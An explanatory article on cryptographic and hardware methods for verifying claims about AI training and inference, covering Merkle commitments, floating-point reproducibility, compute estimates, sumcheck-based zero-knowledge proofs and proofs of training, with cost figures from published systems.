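# Zero-knowledge proofs, trusted hardware and proof-of-learning as evidence for claims about AI training

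## What a training claim says and what checking it requires

A training claim is a statement about how someone produced an AI model, such as which data, training procedure and starting weights they used, or how much computation it took. Developers make such claims in technical reports, to regulators and to customers, and outsiders mostly have to take them on trust. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that a developer could present a false or partial training set without anyone outside knowing. Inspecting the finished model helps little, because it is a file of billions of numbers and nobody can tell from them which documents shaped it. Repeating the training costs as much as the original run, and differences in arithmetic would usually produce a different file anyway.

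Three techniques produce evidence that an outsider can check. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a precisely stated computation correctly, without revealing anything about its private inputs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor, meant to keep out even the machine's operator. It can issue an attestation, which is a report that identifies the software the operator loaded there and is signed with a key rooted in the hardware. Proof-of-learning is a log of a training run, detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of the run and compare results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the tradeoffs between them. Zero-knowledge proofs rely only on cryptography but take far longer to produce than the computation they cover. Trusted hardware is fast, but the user has to trust the chip vendor. Replaying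 a log takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance.

The prover makes the claim and supplies the evidence, and the verifier checks the evidence. The decision-maker is whoever relies on the verifier's result, such as a regulator, auditor, customer or treaty body.

### One training step

A language model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training improves the weights in small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of text from the dataset. In the forward pass, it runs the batch through the model and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the same arithmetic to calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect that error. The optimiser then moves each weight a little in the direction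 that lowers the error. Most optimisers also keep information from earlier steps, called the optimiser state, which helps determine the next update. The widely used AdamW, for example, keeps two running averages for every weight.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a step as a single function:

(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θ is the weights, s the optimiser state, d the batch and f the declared procedure. A training run repeats this step, with each output becoming the next input. A complete check of a run would cover the first state, every batch and every application of f.

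Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a small model of 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs for about 28 days. The run took 80,957 steps, most of them on batches of 4.7 million tokens. They published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimiser state, every 100 steps. Nobody can repeat the next step without the optimiser state, but including it makes checkpoints large. At the precision they used (two bytes for each weight and eight for the two averages the optimiser keeps for it), one checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 700 gigabytes, so a developer has good reason not to keep one for every step.

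Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass, with no optimiser and no change to the weights. Evidence about inference can therefore show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, but it does not show where those weights came from.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A verifier needs a way to identify "the dataset" or "the weights" without receiving them. The usual tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 32-byte string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that share one. A developer who publishes a file's hash makes a commitment to its contents without revealing them, and any later change can be detected because the hash will no longer match. If outsiders could guess the contents, they could confirm the guess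 by hashing it, so a careful developer adds a secret random string to the file before hashing.

A single hash over a whole dataset is awkward, because checking one document against it requires all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this. Take four documents and a hash function H. The developer hashes each document to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes these in pairs, and then hashes the two results together:

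h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)  
h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)  
root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The developer publishes only the root. To show later that document 3 belongs to the set, the developer hands over document 3, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the document to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and compares the result with the published root. A false document 3 would lead to a different root. The verifier receives only hashes derived from the other three documents. Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to what the developer must hand over. Open-1B's training data comprises 332 million documents, so showing that one of them belongs to the set would take 29 hashes, which fit in less than a kilobyte.

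Showing that a document is absent takes more work. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, two neighbouring entries are enough. For example, if the hash of a test question would fall between entries 812 and 813, and the tree shows that these entries are adjacent, the question is not in the set. The verifier also needs assurance that the developer sorted the entries. The method finds only exact copies, because changing one word in a question gives it a different hash.

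The same idea fixes the order of events. Liu and Sharma have the trainer write a record for every step, and a hash links each record to the one before it. Nobody can later remove or rewrite a step in the middle without breaking the chain.

None of this shows that anyone trained on the committed data, or that the data match their description. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* for data that a program fetches from the web: a trusted system can guarantee which site a weather report came from, but not that the report is correct. If the developer publishes the root only after the run, they may have assembled the committed dataset afterwards too.

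### Why two honest runs can differ

A verifier who has the data, the code and the starting weights can repeat the run, but a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the developer cheated. Computers do most of the arithmetic of training in floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after nearly every operation, so the order of the operations affects the result.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three numbers in the 16-bit format FP16. The largest number in that format is 65,504, and the numbers near it are 32 apart.

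(65,504 + (−65,504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1  
65,504 + ((−65,504) + 1) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second line, the sum in the inner brackets should be −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost.

A model's matrix multiplications consist of long sums, which a GPU splits among many parallel units and recombines in an order that depends on the chip and the software. Badash and colleagues show a four-term product that comes out as 0 on an Nvidia L40S GPU and as 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. The difference is tiny, but training feeds every result into the next step. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the initial weights led to vastly different final models.

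A mismatch between two runs therefore doesn't prove cheating. The verifier can allow for small differences, but Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could then make harmful changes too small to notice. The alternative is to remove the differences, and Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this. A deterministic computation gives the same result each time on the same machine, which is already possible with most machine-learning software. A reproducible computation gives the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware. They made the training of Open-1B reproducible by fixing the order of every sum, along with the batches and the communication between machines, but it ran about five times slower than with optimised standard software.

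Other methods add less overhead but guarantee less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic routines for a very large model with minimal loss of speed, though a verifier using different chips may not get the same bits. Badash and colleagues leave the training run unchanged and simulate the GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Their results matched exactly in every test, across three generations of Nvidia hardware, but they had to know which GPU had done the work. A full replay would also have to reproduce the rest of the computation correctly. So honest runs differ by default, but a developer who plans for verification can prevent this by accepting some overhead.

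### A running example and four kinds of claim

The later sections return to one example. A developer has published a cryptographic commitment to dataset D and makes three claims: it trained a 70-billion-parameter model from random weights on 15 trillion tokens of D, test set T was not in D, and the run used fewer than 10^25 operations. Each claim needs different evidence.

The developer's first claim is about which computation ran: θ₀ was random, and every later state followed from the one before it by f. Stating f in full requires more than naming an algorithm. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers record training scripts, library versions, learning-rate schedules, batch sizes, random seeds and the type of chip. The starting weights also need checking, because a developer who began with somebody else's model and then followed the declared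 procedure would pass a check of every step, even though the claim was false. A public seed closes this gap if the random numbers depend on nothing else, since anyone can then regenerate the starting weights. Open-1B does this with the seed 42.

A claim about data is either that a document was used in training or that it was not, and Liu and Sharma provide a separate query for each. To show that a document was used, the developer needs a Merkle path and evidence that some step used the batch containing it. To show that it was not used, the developer has to account for every step, because one undeclared batch is enough to make the claim false. A few documents may be enough to do damage. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a handful of data points sufficed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In the example, most readers will take "T was not in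 D" to mean that the model was never trained on T, but that follows only if the run used no data outside D.

The amount of computation is easier to estimate than to verify. In the forward pass each parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which is how *ScAn-Bench* (2026) arrives at the usual factor of 6. For the example this gives

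6 × (70 × 10^9 parameters) × (15 × 10^12 tokens) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 63 per cent of the ceiling, which the developer has taken from the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities (European Commission, *Article 51*). But the formula covers only one run, and the total depends on what else is counted. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as separate items. A recital of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also includes the generation of synthetic data. Suppose that a 400-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion of the tokens in D. That took only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 operations. The total is then 1.03 × 10^25, which exceeds the ceiling even if every entry in the training log is true.

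A verifier can also estimate the number of operations from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they reached. *Thomson* (2026) contains such an estimate for a much smaller training effort. Even at full speed, the chips could have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 operations, so the developers could show that they were below 10^25 without evidence of utilisation. The 70-billion-parameter run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, those chip-hours could yield 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above 10^25, so the verifier needs evidence of utilisation. Utilisation varies widely. Donaghy and colleagues measured about 40 per cent for standard software on one eight-GPU machine and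 about 5 per cent for their own reproducible run.

A complete log of one run also cannot show that a developer's total stayed below an upper limit. It establishes only a minimum for that total, because it cannot rule out a second run elsewhere. The European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* therefore treats undeclared runs as a verification problem alongside declared ones.

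The example contains no claim about a property of the finished model, such as its accuracy or safety, but the developer presumably wants to publish a score on T and have people believe that it reflects ability and not memory. A verifier can often test properties of the finished model without knowing its history. Xia and colleagues describe a proof that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the work required does not grow with the number of training steps. The proof would also succeed for a model that had memorised those inputs. A verified history does not establish good properties either. Donaghy and colleagues say that their own audit does not remove biases from the model. History matters most for properties that testing is likely to miss. An auditor who does not know what triggers a backdoor may never find it by trying inputs, but might find the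 training documents that planted it.

### Admissible evidence and sufficient evidence

An admissibility decision determines whether evidence may count toward a stated claim for a stated purpose, not whether the claim is true. The word "admissibility" comes from law, where a judge may have to rule on whether a jury can hear a piece of evidence before the jury considers how much it proves. No technical standard for AI evidence appears to have that name.

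Engineers have built similar filters under other names. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks the signatures and records accompanying a model before an organisation lets the model into its systems, and then allows, quarantines or blocks it. The gate quarantines a model when the evidence for it is insufficient, rather than when there is evidence against it. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, separates the stages more sharply. The system accepts an item of evidence only if the item passes checks such as those on its signature and freshness. It treats the evidence as sufficient only when it has an accepted item of every type the rule requires, so extra items of one type cannot make up for a missing item of another. Whether to permit the action is a separate decision.

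In the example, suppose that the developer published the Merkle root of D before training began. The root is admissible evidence on whether T was in D, and with a properly sorted tree it may come close to sufficient, at least for exact copies. It is also admissible on whether the model ever saw T, but clearly insufficient, because it does not show what else entered the run. It has no bearing on whether the starting weights were random, so a decision-maker should not count it toward that part of the claim, however sound the cryptography. Even a flawless signature does not establish that a report is true. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, makes explicit that anyone who holds a valid key can sign a false one.

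Whether evidence is acceptable depends as much on the purpose of the check as on the claim. A customer that already relies on a chip maker for its own servers may reasonably accept an attestation signed with that company's keys. A treaty body might refuse the same attestation if some member states believe the chip maker's government could obtain those keys.

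## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model produced an output

A treaty body that trusts no chip maker could still accept a zero-knowledge proof, because checking the proof doesn't require trusting the machine that produced it. Researchers have mostly built such proofs for inference, where they address a commercial problem. As Qu, Sun and colleagues explain in *zkGPT*, a provider can cut costs by answering with a smaller model than the one it advertises, and users may never find out.

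To rule this out, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and sends a proof along with each answer. The proof covers a statement of this form:

The prover knows weights W that match the published commitment, and the program f turns W and the input x into the output y.

The verifier sees the commitment, f, x and y, but not W. A proof system is complete if an honest prover with a true statement always passes the check. It is sound if a false statement has at most a small, stated probability of passing, however the prover cheats. In most practical systems, soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, and designers state the limit in bits. At 100 bits of security, a forger would need roughly 2^100 (about 10^30) operations to expect one success.

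Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. Cryptographers make this precise with a simulator, a program that doesn't have W but can produce proofs that the verifier can't tell from real ones. If such a program exists, real proofs can't reveal W. The simulator doesn't break soundness, because it has an advantage that a real prover lacks, such as knowing the verifier's random choices in advance.

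### Turning a model into exact arithmetic

Proof systems work in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime number p, where counting starts again at 0 after p − 1. Modulo 101, for instance, 60 + 60 is 19, and 98 represents −3. Field arithmetic never rounds, so two computers that correctly run the same calculation get the same result. Real systems use primes of between 31 and about 256 bits.

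A model's weights are floating-point numbers, so the prover has to convert them to integers. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, does this for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, by multiplying every number by a power of two and rounding. With a factor of 2^8 = 256, 0.75 becomes 192 and 0.5 becomes 128. Their product is 24,576, which is 0.375 × 2^16, so the prover divides by 256 to return to the original scale and gets 96, which is 0.375 × 2^8. The proof has to cover this rescaling too, and p has to be large enough that no sum wraps around.

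The result is a fixed-point copy of the model, whose answers can differ slightly from the original's. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models. The prover runs the forward pass on the copy and keeps every intermediate value. These values form the witness, and the proof must show that they satisfy all the equations that make up f.

### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

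Most of the computation in a forward pass is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check a sum over 2^n terms in n short rounds without adding up the terms.

Take the polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The prover claims that the four values add up to 11, which is true:

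g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 0 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 11

In the first round, the prover adds up over y only and leaves x as a variable:

s₁(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 2X + (3X + 3) = 5X + 3

The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 3 + 8 = 11, as claimed. It then draws a random number, the challenge, which here is 4, and calculates s₁(4) = 23. The prover now has to show that g(4,0) + g(4,1) = 23, a sum with half as many terms. It sends

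s₂(Y) = g(4,Y) = 8 + 7Y

and the verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = 8 + 15 = 23. The next challenge is 5, which gives s₂(5) = 43. No variables remain, so the verifier calculates g(4,5) = 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 directly. The values agree and it accepts.

Suppose instead that the prover claims a sum of 12. It can't send 5X + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so it has to send a false line such as 6X + 3, whose values add up to 3 + 9 = 12. At the challenge 4 this line gives 27, while the true value is 23. The prover now needs another false line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, such as 8 + 11Y, which gives 8 + 19. At the challenge 5 this line gives 63. The verifier computes that g(4,5) is 43, not 63, and rejects the proof.

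The prover would have escaped detection only if a challenge had equaled the value of X where a false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once (6X + 3 and 5X + 3 cross at X = 0), so the chance of this is at most 1/p in each round. Over n rounds with polynomials of degree d, the chance is at most nd/p.

The prover must also not know the challenge before it sends the polynomial. If it had known the challenge would be 4, it could have sent 77X + 18. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the false 12, but its value at X = 4 is the true 23, so the prover could have answered honestly from then on.

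Most systems use the Fiat–Shamir heuristic to avoid the inconvenience of a live exchange with a verifier. The prover gets each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't choose a polynomial to suit the challenge. This produces a file that anyone can check later, called a zkSNARK when it is also short. But the prover can try many false polynomials in private and send only the one that works. With 12 rounds, polynomials of degree 2 and a 31-bit prime, each attempt has about a one in 90 million chance of working, and a computer can make that many attempts quickly. Systems with small primes therefore draw their challenges from a larger field.

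The version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested still relies on a verifier sending random challenges during the proof. The proof convinces that verifier, but a decision-maker who sees only the transcript can't rule out that the prover and verifier agreed on the challenges beforehand. Plain sumcheck also isn't zero-knowledge, because the polynomials the prover sends, such as 5X + 3, reveal something about g. The prover has to mask them with random values.

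To apply sumcheck to a matrix product C = AB, the prover and verifier treat the matrices as polynomials like g. The verifier asks for the value of C at a random point. If even one entry of C is wrong, the value at that point is almost certainly wrong, so checking one sum tests the whole matrix. Checking a sum over 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

At the end, the verifier needs one value from each of A and B. B holds the weights, so the prover opens the commitment at that point to show that the value is consistent with the published fingerprint. A is the output of the previous layer, so its value becomes a new claim about that layer. The checks continue backwards through the network until they reach the input, which the verifier has.

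The opening ties the proof to a particular model, and programmers can implement it incorrectly. Xia and colleagues found that a proof still passed in a reworked version of zkLLM's code after they altered the weights, because the code did not bind the weights' values to the claim. The error was in the code rather than the protocol, but a decision-maker who relies on a proof also relies on the software that checks it.

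Wang uses a related shortcut in place of sumcheck. The prover multiplies each entry of the product by a different power of a random number z and adds the results, which turns the matrix equation into a single equation between numbers. For 2,048 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this reduces the number of constraints from roughly 34 billion to about 25 million.

### Checking the other functions with tables

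Between the matrix products, a language model applies functions that are hard to build from additions and multiplications. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero.

For functions such as GELU, the prover and verifier agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs. GELU turns 1 into about 0.84, so at a scale of 256 its table has the row (256, 215). A lookup argument then proves that every pair the prover used appears in the table. A prover who wrote 300 instead of 215 would fail, because the table has no row (256, 300). The amount of computation grows with the number of lookups and the size of the table. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, but one for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion, so designers keep the numbers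 short or split them into pieces.

Checking an answer is sometimes easier than calculating it. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer at a similar size, needs a square root. Wang has the prover supply the root and checks it with two inequalities. For the square root of 50, the prover supplies 7, and the proof shows that 7² ≤ 50 < 8².

### What inference proofs cost

Xia and colleagues collected the costs that developers report for their own systems. The table shows these figures and adds FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

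| System | Model | Reported speed of proving | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for a 2,048-token forward pass | 0.39 | one Nvidia A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per inference | about 0.68 | CPU server |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | up to 174 tokens per minute | 0.34 or more | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | up to 86 tokens per minute | 0.69 or more | CPU server |
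| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | not given per minute | about 0.30 | CPU server |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | 0.019 | one Nvidia H100 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second | 0.009 | one Nvidia H100 GPU |

The systems in the table differ in security level, number format, text length, hardware and what they prove, so the rows are not a ranking. zkLLM and zkGPT prove one forward pass over an existing text. DeepProve and zkAgent prove a whole generated sequence at once, which avoids proving the growing context again for each new token.

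Checking a proof takes far less computation than generating one. DeepProve's proofs take between 1 and 3.7 seconds to verify, and a zkLLM proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes.

Xia and colleagues also ran some of the systems. DeepProve reached 57 tokens per minute in a setting where its developers report 64. For zkLLM, they measured one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and extrapolated that proving a full pass over 2,048 tokens would take about 25 minutes. That is nearly twice the time zkLLM's developers report for a 13-billion-parameter model, though the two measurements used different versions of the GPU and different code. Proving the layer took 249 times as long as computing it.

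The Gemma 4 result is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM's, for a model more than twice the size. It comes from Attestable, an Israeli start-up founded in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the company's technical post at length. The proof covers inference on up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can handle. It handles non-linear operations in floating point but rounds the inputs to every matrix multiplication to 8-bit integers. So it shows that an 8-bit version of the model produced the answer, which may not be the version a customer thinks they are using.

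Attestable claims 100 bits of security, including against quantum computers. When noze examined the post in August 2026, it did not name the proof system or give the parameters an outsider would need to calculate the security level. It also left out the total proving time and the prover's memory requirements. A regulator could treat the speed as a sign of what is feasible, but would need the missing details before relying on one of these proofs.

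FlashProve is newer than the systems in the survey. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The speed in the table comes from Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of its weights, so there is less arithmetic to prove per token than its 400 billion parameters suggest. Even so, Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Anthropic has released the code, so outsiders can examine it.

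### Why proving is slow

Xia and colleagues give four reasons for the gap between running a model and proving that it ran. One is that AI chips have dedicated circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits, so a chip has to build each multiplication from many smaller ones. Until recently, provers did not use the fastest circuits on a GPU.

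The witness is also much larger than the model. Ordinary inference can discard an intermediate value once the next layer has used it, but a proof must account for every intermediate value and table lookup. DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of main memory for a Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters and a 1,024-token prompt.

The prover then has to commit to these values, either by encoding and hashing them or by using elliptic-curve operations, which take even more computation. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to about 1.1 gigabytes of data and proving one statement about it took 463 seconds on a fast server processor.

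Finally, when the witness does not fit in the GPU's memory, the prover has to move parts of it out and back in. This took at most 8 per cent of the proving time in their own measurements. Running out of memory altogether was the more serious problem, and a 7-billion-parameter model failed in every DeepProve configuration they tried.

None of these costs is always the largest. In zkLLM, opening commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens, but computing the witness took the most at 2,048. A faster circuit for one operation may therefore do little to reduce the total time. The weights stay the same from one answer to the next, so the provider can commit to them once and reuse the commitment. In DeepProve, this one-time setup took between 295 and 460 seconds, longer than the proof for a 64-token prompt.

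### Proving a benchmark score

In the running example, the developer wants people to believe its score on test set T. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, show how to prove such a score for a model with private weights. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on every test input and proves that each answer came from the committed weights. Anyone can then work out the score from the answers. They tested the method on small models, including one that reads handwritten digits. The proofs for that model totalled less than 100 megabytes.

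Proving the outputs of larger models is now feasible. If T has 10,000 questions and each involves 500 tokens, the developer has to prove 5 million tokens. On one GPU, this would take about 23 days at zkLLM's rate, 26 hours at Attestable's and 13 hours at FlashProve's. A 70-billion-parameter model would probably take longer than Gemma 4, but the developer can divide the questions among many GPUs.

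The developer also has to decide how much to disclose. Publishing every answer lets outsiders use the same proofs to check other things, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people, but competitors could train a copy of the model on the answers. South and colleagues describe an additional proof that reveals only the final score. The verifier then has to examine the code that calculates the score, and nobody can use the answers to check anything else later. Either way, the proofs reveal the model's general architecture.

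A score is of little use to customers if the provider then serves them a different model. South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer immediately and deliver the proof later, or prove only the answers that a customer challenges. If the provider used another model for 1 per cent of its answers and a customer challenged 300 answers at random, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one came from the other model. Challenges work only if the provider has recorded any random choices the model made in generating the text, because otherwise an honest provider may be unable to reproduce the answer.

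These proofs, like other evidence about inference, do not show how the weights were produced. The developer could have copied the weights from a competitor or trained them on T. A proof of the weights' origin would also have to cover the gradient updates.

An inference proof does not establish that a model's effective size matches its parameter count. Xia and colleagues cite an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. A crude version would set all the weights in most layers to zero. In a typical language model, each layer adds its result to its input, so these layers would change nothing. The proof would still be valid for, say, a model with 70 billion parameters, even though most of them had no effect on the output.

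An inference proof is useful for a training claim mainly when combined with evidence about the training run. If that evidence ends with a commitment to the final checkpoint, and the inference proof uses the same commitment, the verifier knows that the benchmark score belongs to the model from that run. But the two commitments will often differ, because training produces floating-point weights and most of these proof systems commit to a fixed-point copy, which has a different hash. The developer must then either prove that it made the copy by rounding those weights or use a proof system that handles the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic.

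## Zero-knowledge proofs that a model was trained as stated

To prove where a model's weights came from, a developer has to prove the steps that produced them. The statement for step t is:

The prover knows weights θₜ, an optimiser state sₜ and a batch dₜ that match the public commitments for step t, and the declared procedure f turns these values into θₜ₊₁ and sₜ₊₁ that match the public commitments for step t + 1.

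The verifier sees the commitments and f, but not the weights or the data. Each step begins with the commitment that ended the previous one, so the developer can't swap in other weights between steps. A Merkle path must also connect each batch to the root of dataset D, and the initial weights must come from a public seed or a public model.

In the running example, proofs of all the steps would establish the developer's first claim, about the starting weights, the data and the procedure. If T was not in D, they would also show that the model was never trained on T, because no text outside D could have entered the run. For the third claim, the proofs would give an exact count of the operations in this run but would not rule out other runs.

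*ZKBoost* (2026), a system for models built from decision trees, defines what a proof of training must guarantee. Completeness and zero knowledge work as they do for inference, but soundness must be stronger. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the training procedure derives from it. Proving only that a suitable dataset exists would show very little, because files vastly outnumber 32-byte hashes and some file almost certainly matches any given hash.

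The verifier also has to know f. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. A developer could hide individual settings such as the learning rate behind a commitment, but not the algorithm.

### What training adds to the work

For each weight matrix, an inference proof has to cover one matrix product and a training proof three. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to get Y = XW. Let G be the gradient for Y, a table of how a slight change in each entry of Y would affect the error. The backward pass then calculates

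gradient for the weights = XᵀG  
gradient for the input = GWᵀ

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The optimiser uses the first result to change W, and the second becomes G for the layer before. Sumcheck can handle all three products.

The backward pass also uses the derivatives of the non-linear functions, which need their own lookup tables. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one table for a model's activation function and another for its derivative. The witness also grows, because it now includes all the gradients. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

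Training also needs more numerical precision than inference. At the scale of 256 from the inference example, a gradient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01 give an update of 0.001, or about a quarter of a unit, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. At a scale of 32,768, the same update is 33 units. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) reports how long it took to prove one training step on a single image for MobileNet v2, a small image classifier. The proof took 47.5 seconds at a scale of 4,096 and 328 seconds at 32,768, because a finer scale needs larger lookup tables.

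They also round to the nearest integer, where earlier inference provers rounded down, and this improved accuracy by up to 11 per cent. To show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest integer, the proof checks that

2a + c = 2cb + r

for some r from 0 to 2c − 1. For 7/4, this gives 14 + 4 = 8 × 2 + 2, so b is 2. Rounding down would have given 1.

The optimiser adds more work to the proof. Liao and colleagues prove training with plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) covers AdamW, which needs two running averages, a square root and a division for each trained weight.

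Fixed-point arithmetic creates a problem for training proofs that inference proofs don't have. If the developer trained in floating point and then repeated the run in fixed point to prove it, the second run would produce a different model. The developer therefore has to train in the proof system's arithmetic from the start, or use a prover that reproduces the GPU's arithmetic exactly. Akgül and colleagues took the first approach, with approximations for softmax and GELU. Their models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2 to 3 per cent.

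### Folding many proofs into one

If each training step had its own proof, the verifier of a run like Open-1B's would have to check 80,957 proofs. The chances of error would also add up. If each of a million proofs has at most a 2^−100 chance of passing for a false step, the chance that any false step passes is at most about 2^−80.

Recursive composition replaces all these proofs with one. It works because checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it did the check:

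- Proof 1 shows that step 1 was correct.
- Proof 2 shows that step 2 was correct and that proof 1 passes the check.
- Proof 3 shows that step 3 was correct and that proof 2 passes the check.

The verifier checks only the last proof, which covers the whole run and is no longer than the second proof. The developer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance and can stop at any point with a valid proof.

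The prover still has to prove every step, and now the checks as well. A check that takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor requires much more computation when the prover has to express its hashing or elliptic-curve operations as equations in a finite field. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reduces this computation by combining the openings of many commitments. The paper's system, Kaizen, is 43 times faster than general-purpose recursion and needs at most 1/224 of the memory.

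*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) folds the proofs in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. A prover with many machines can then merge neighbouring pairs at the same time, so 1,000 proofs need only ten rounds of merging. This can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total work.

### From small networks to large language models

*zkDL* (2023) was an early system for proving the training of deep networks. Inference proofs often work backwards through a network one layer at a time. After a training step, the developer already has every intermediate value, so zkDL instead commits to all of them, proves the layers in parallel and then proves that the layers are consistent with one another. Accounts of its speed differ. For a network with 10 million parameters, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for a forward and backward pass, while *A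 Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* gives less than a second for a batch of 64.

Kaizen added recursion. Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested it on what *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes as a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11, with 10 million parameters. Their first version took 22 minutes per training iteration on a batch of 16 images. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of 882 seconds, about 15 minutes. At that speed, 10,000 iterations would take 102 days.

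SUMMER needs 70.1 seconds per iteration for a recurrent network with 12 million parameters. The network reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward, so the proof must show that it used the same weights at every character and passed its memory on correctly. Because VGG-11 is a different kind of network, the shorter time is not all due to a better proof system.

Liao and colleagues moved to models with 3 to 13 billion parameters by proving low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation than full training. LoRA freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a frozen matrix W, it trains two thin matrices B and A and uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. Liao and colleagues train such additions for only one weight matrix in each layer. Their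 system, which they later renamed VeriLoRA, took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

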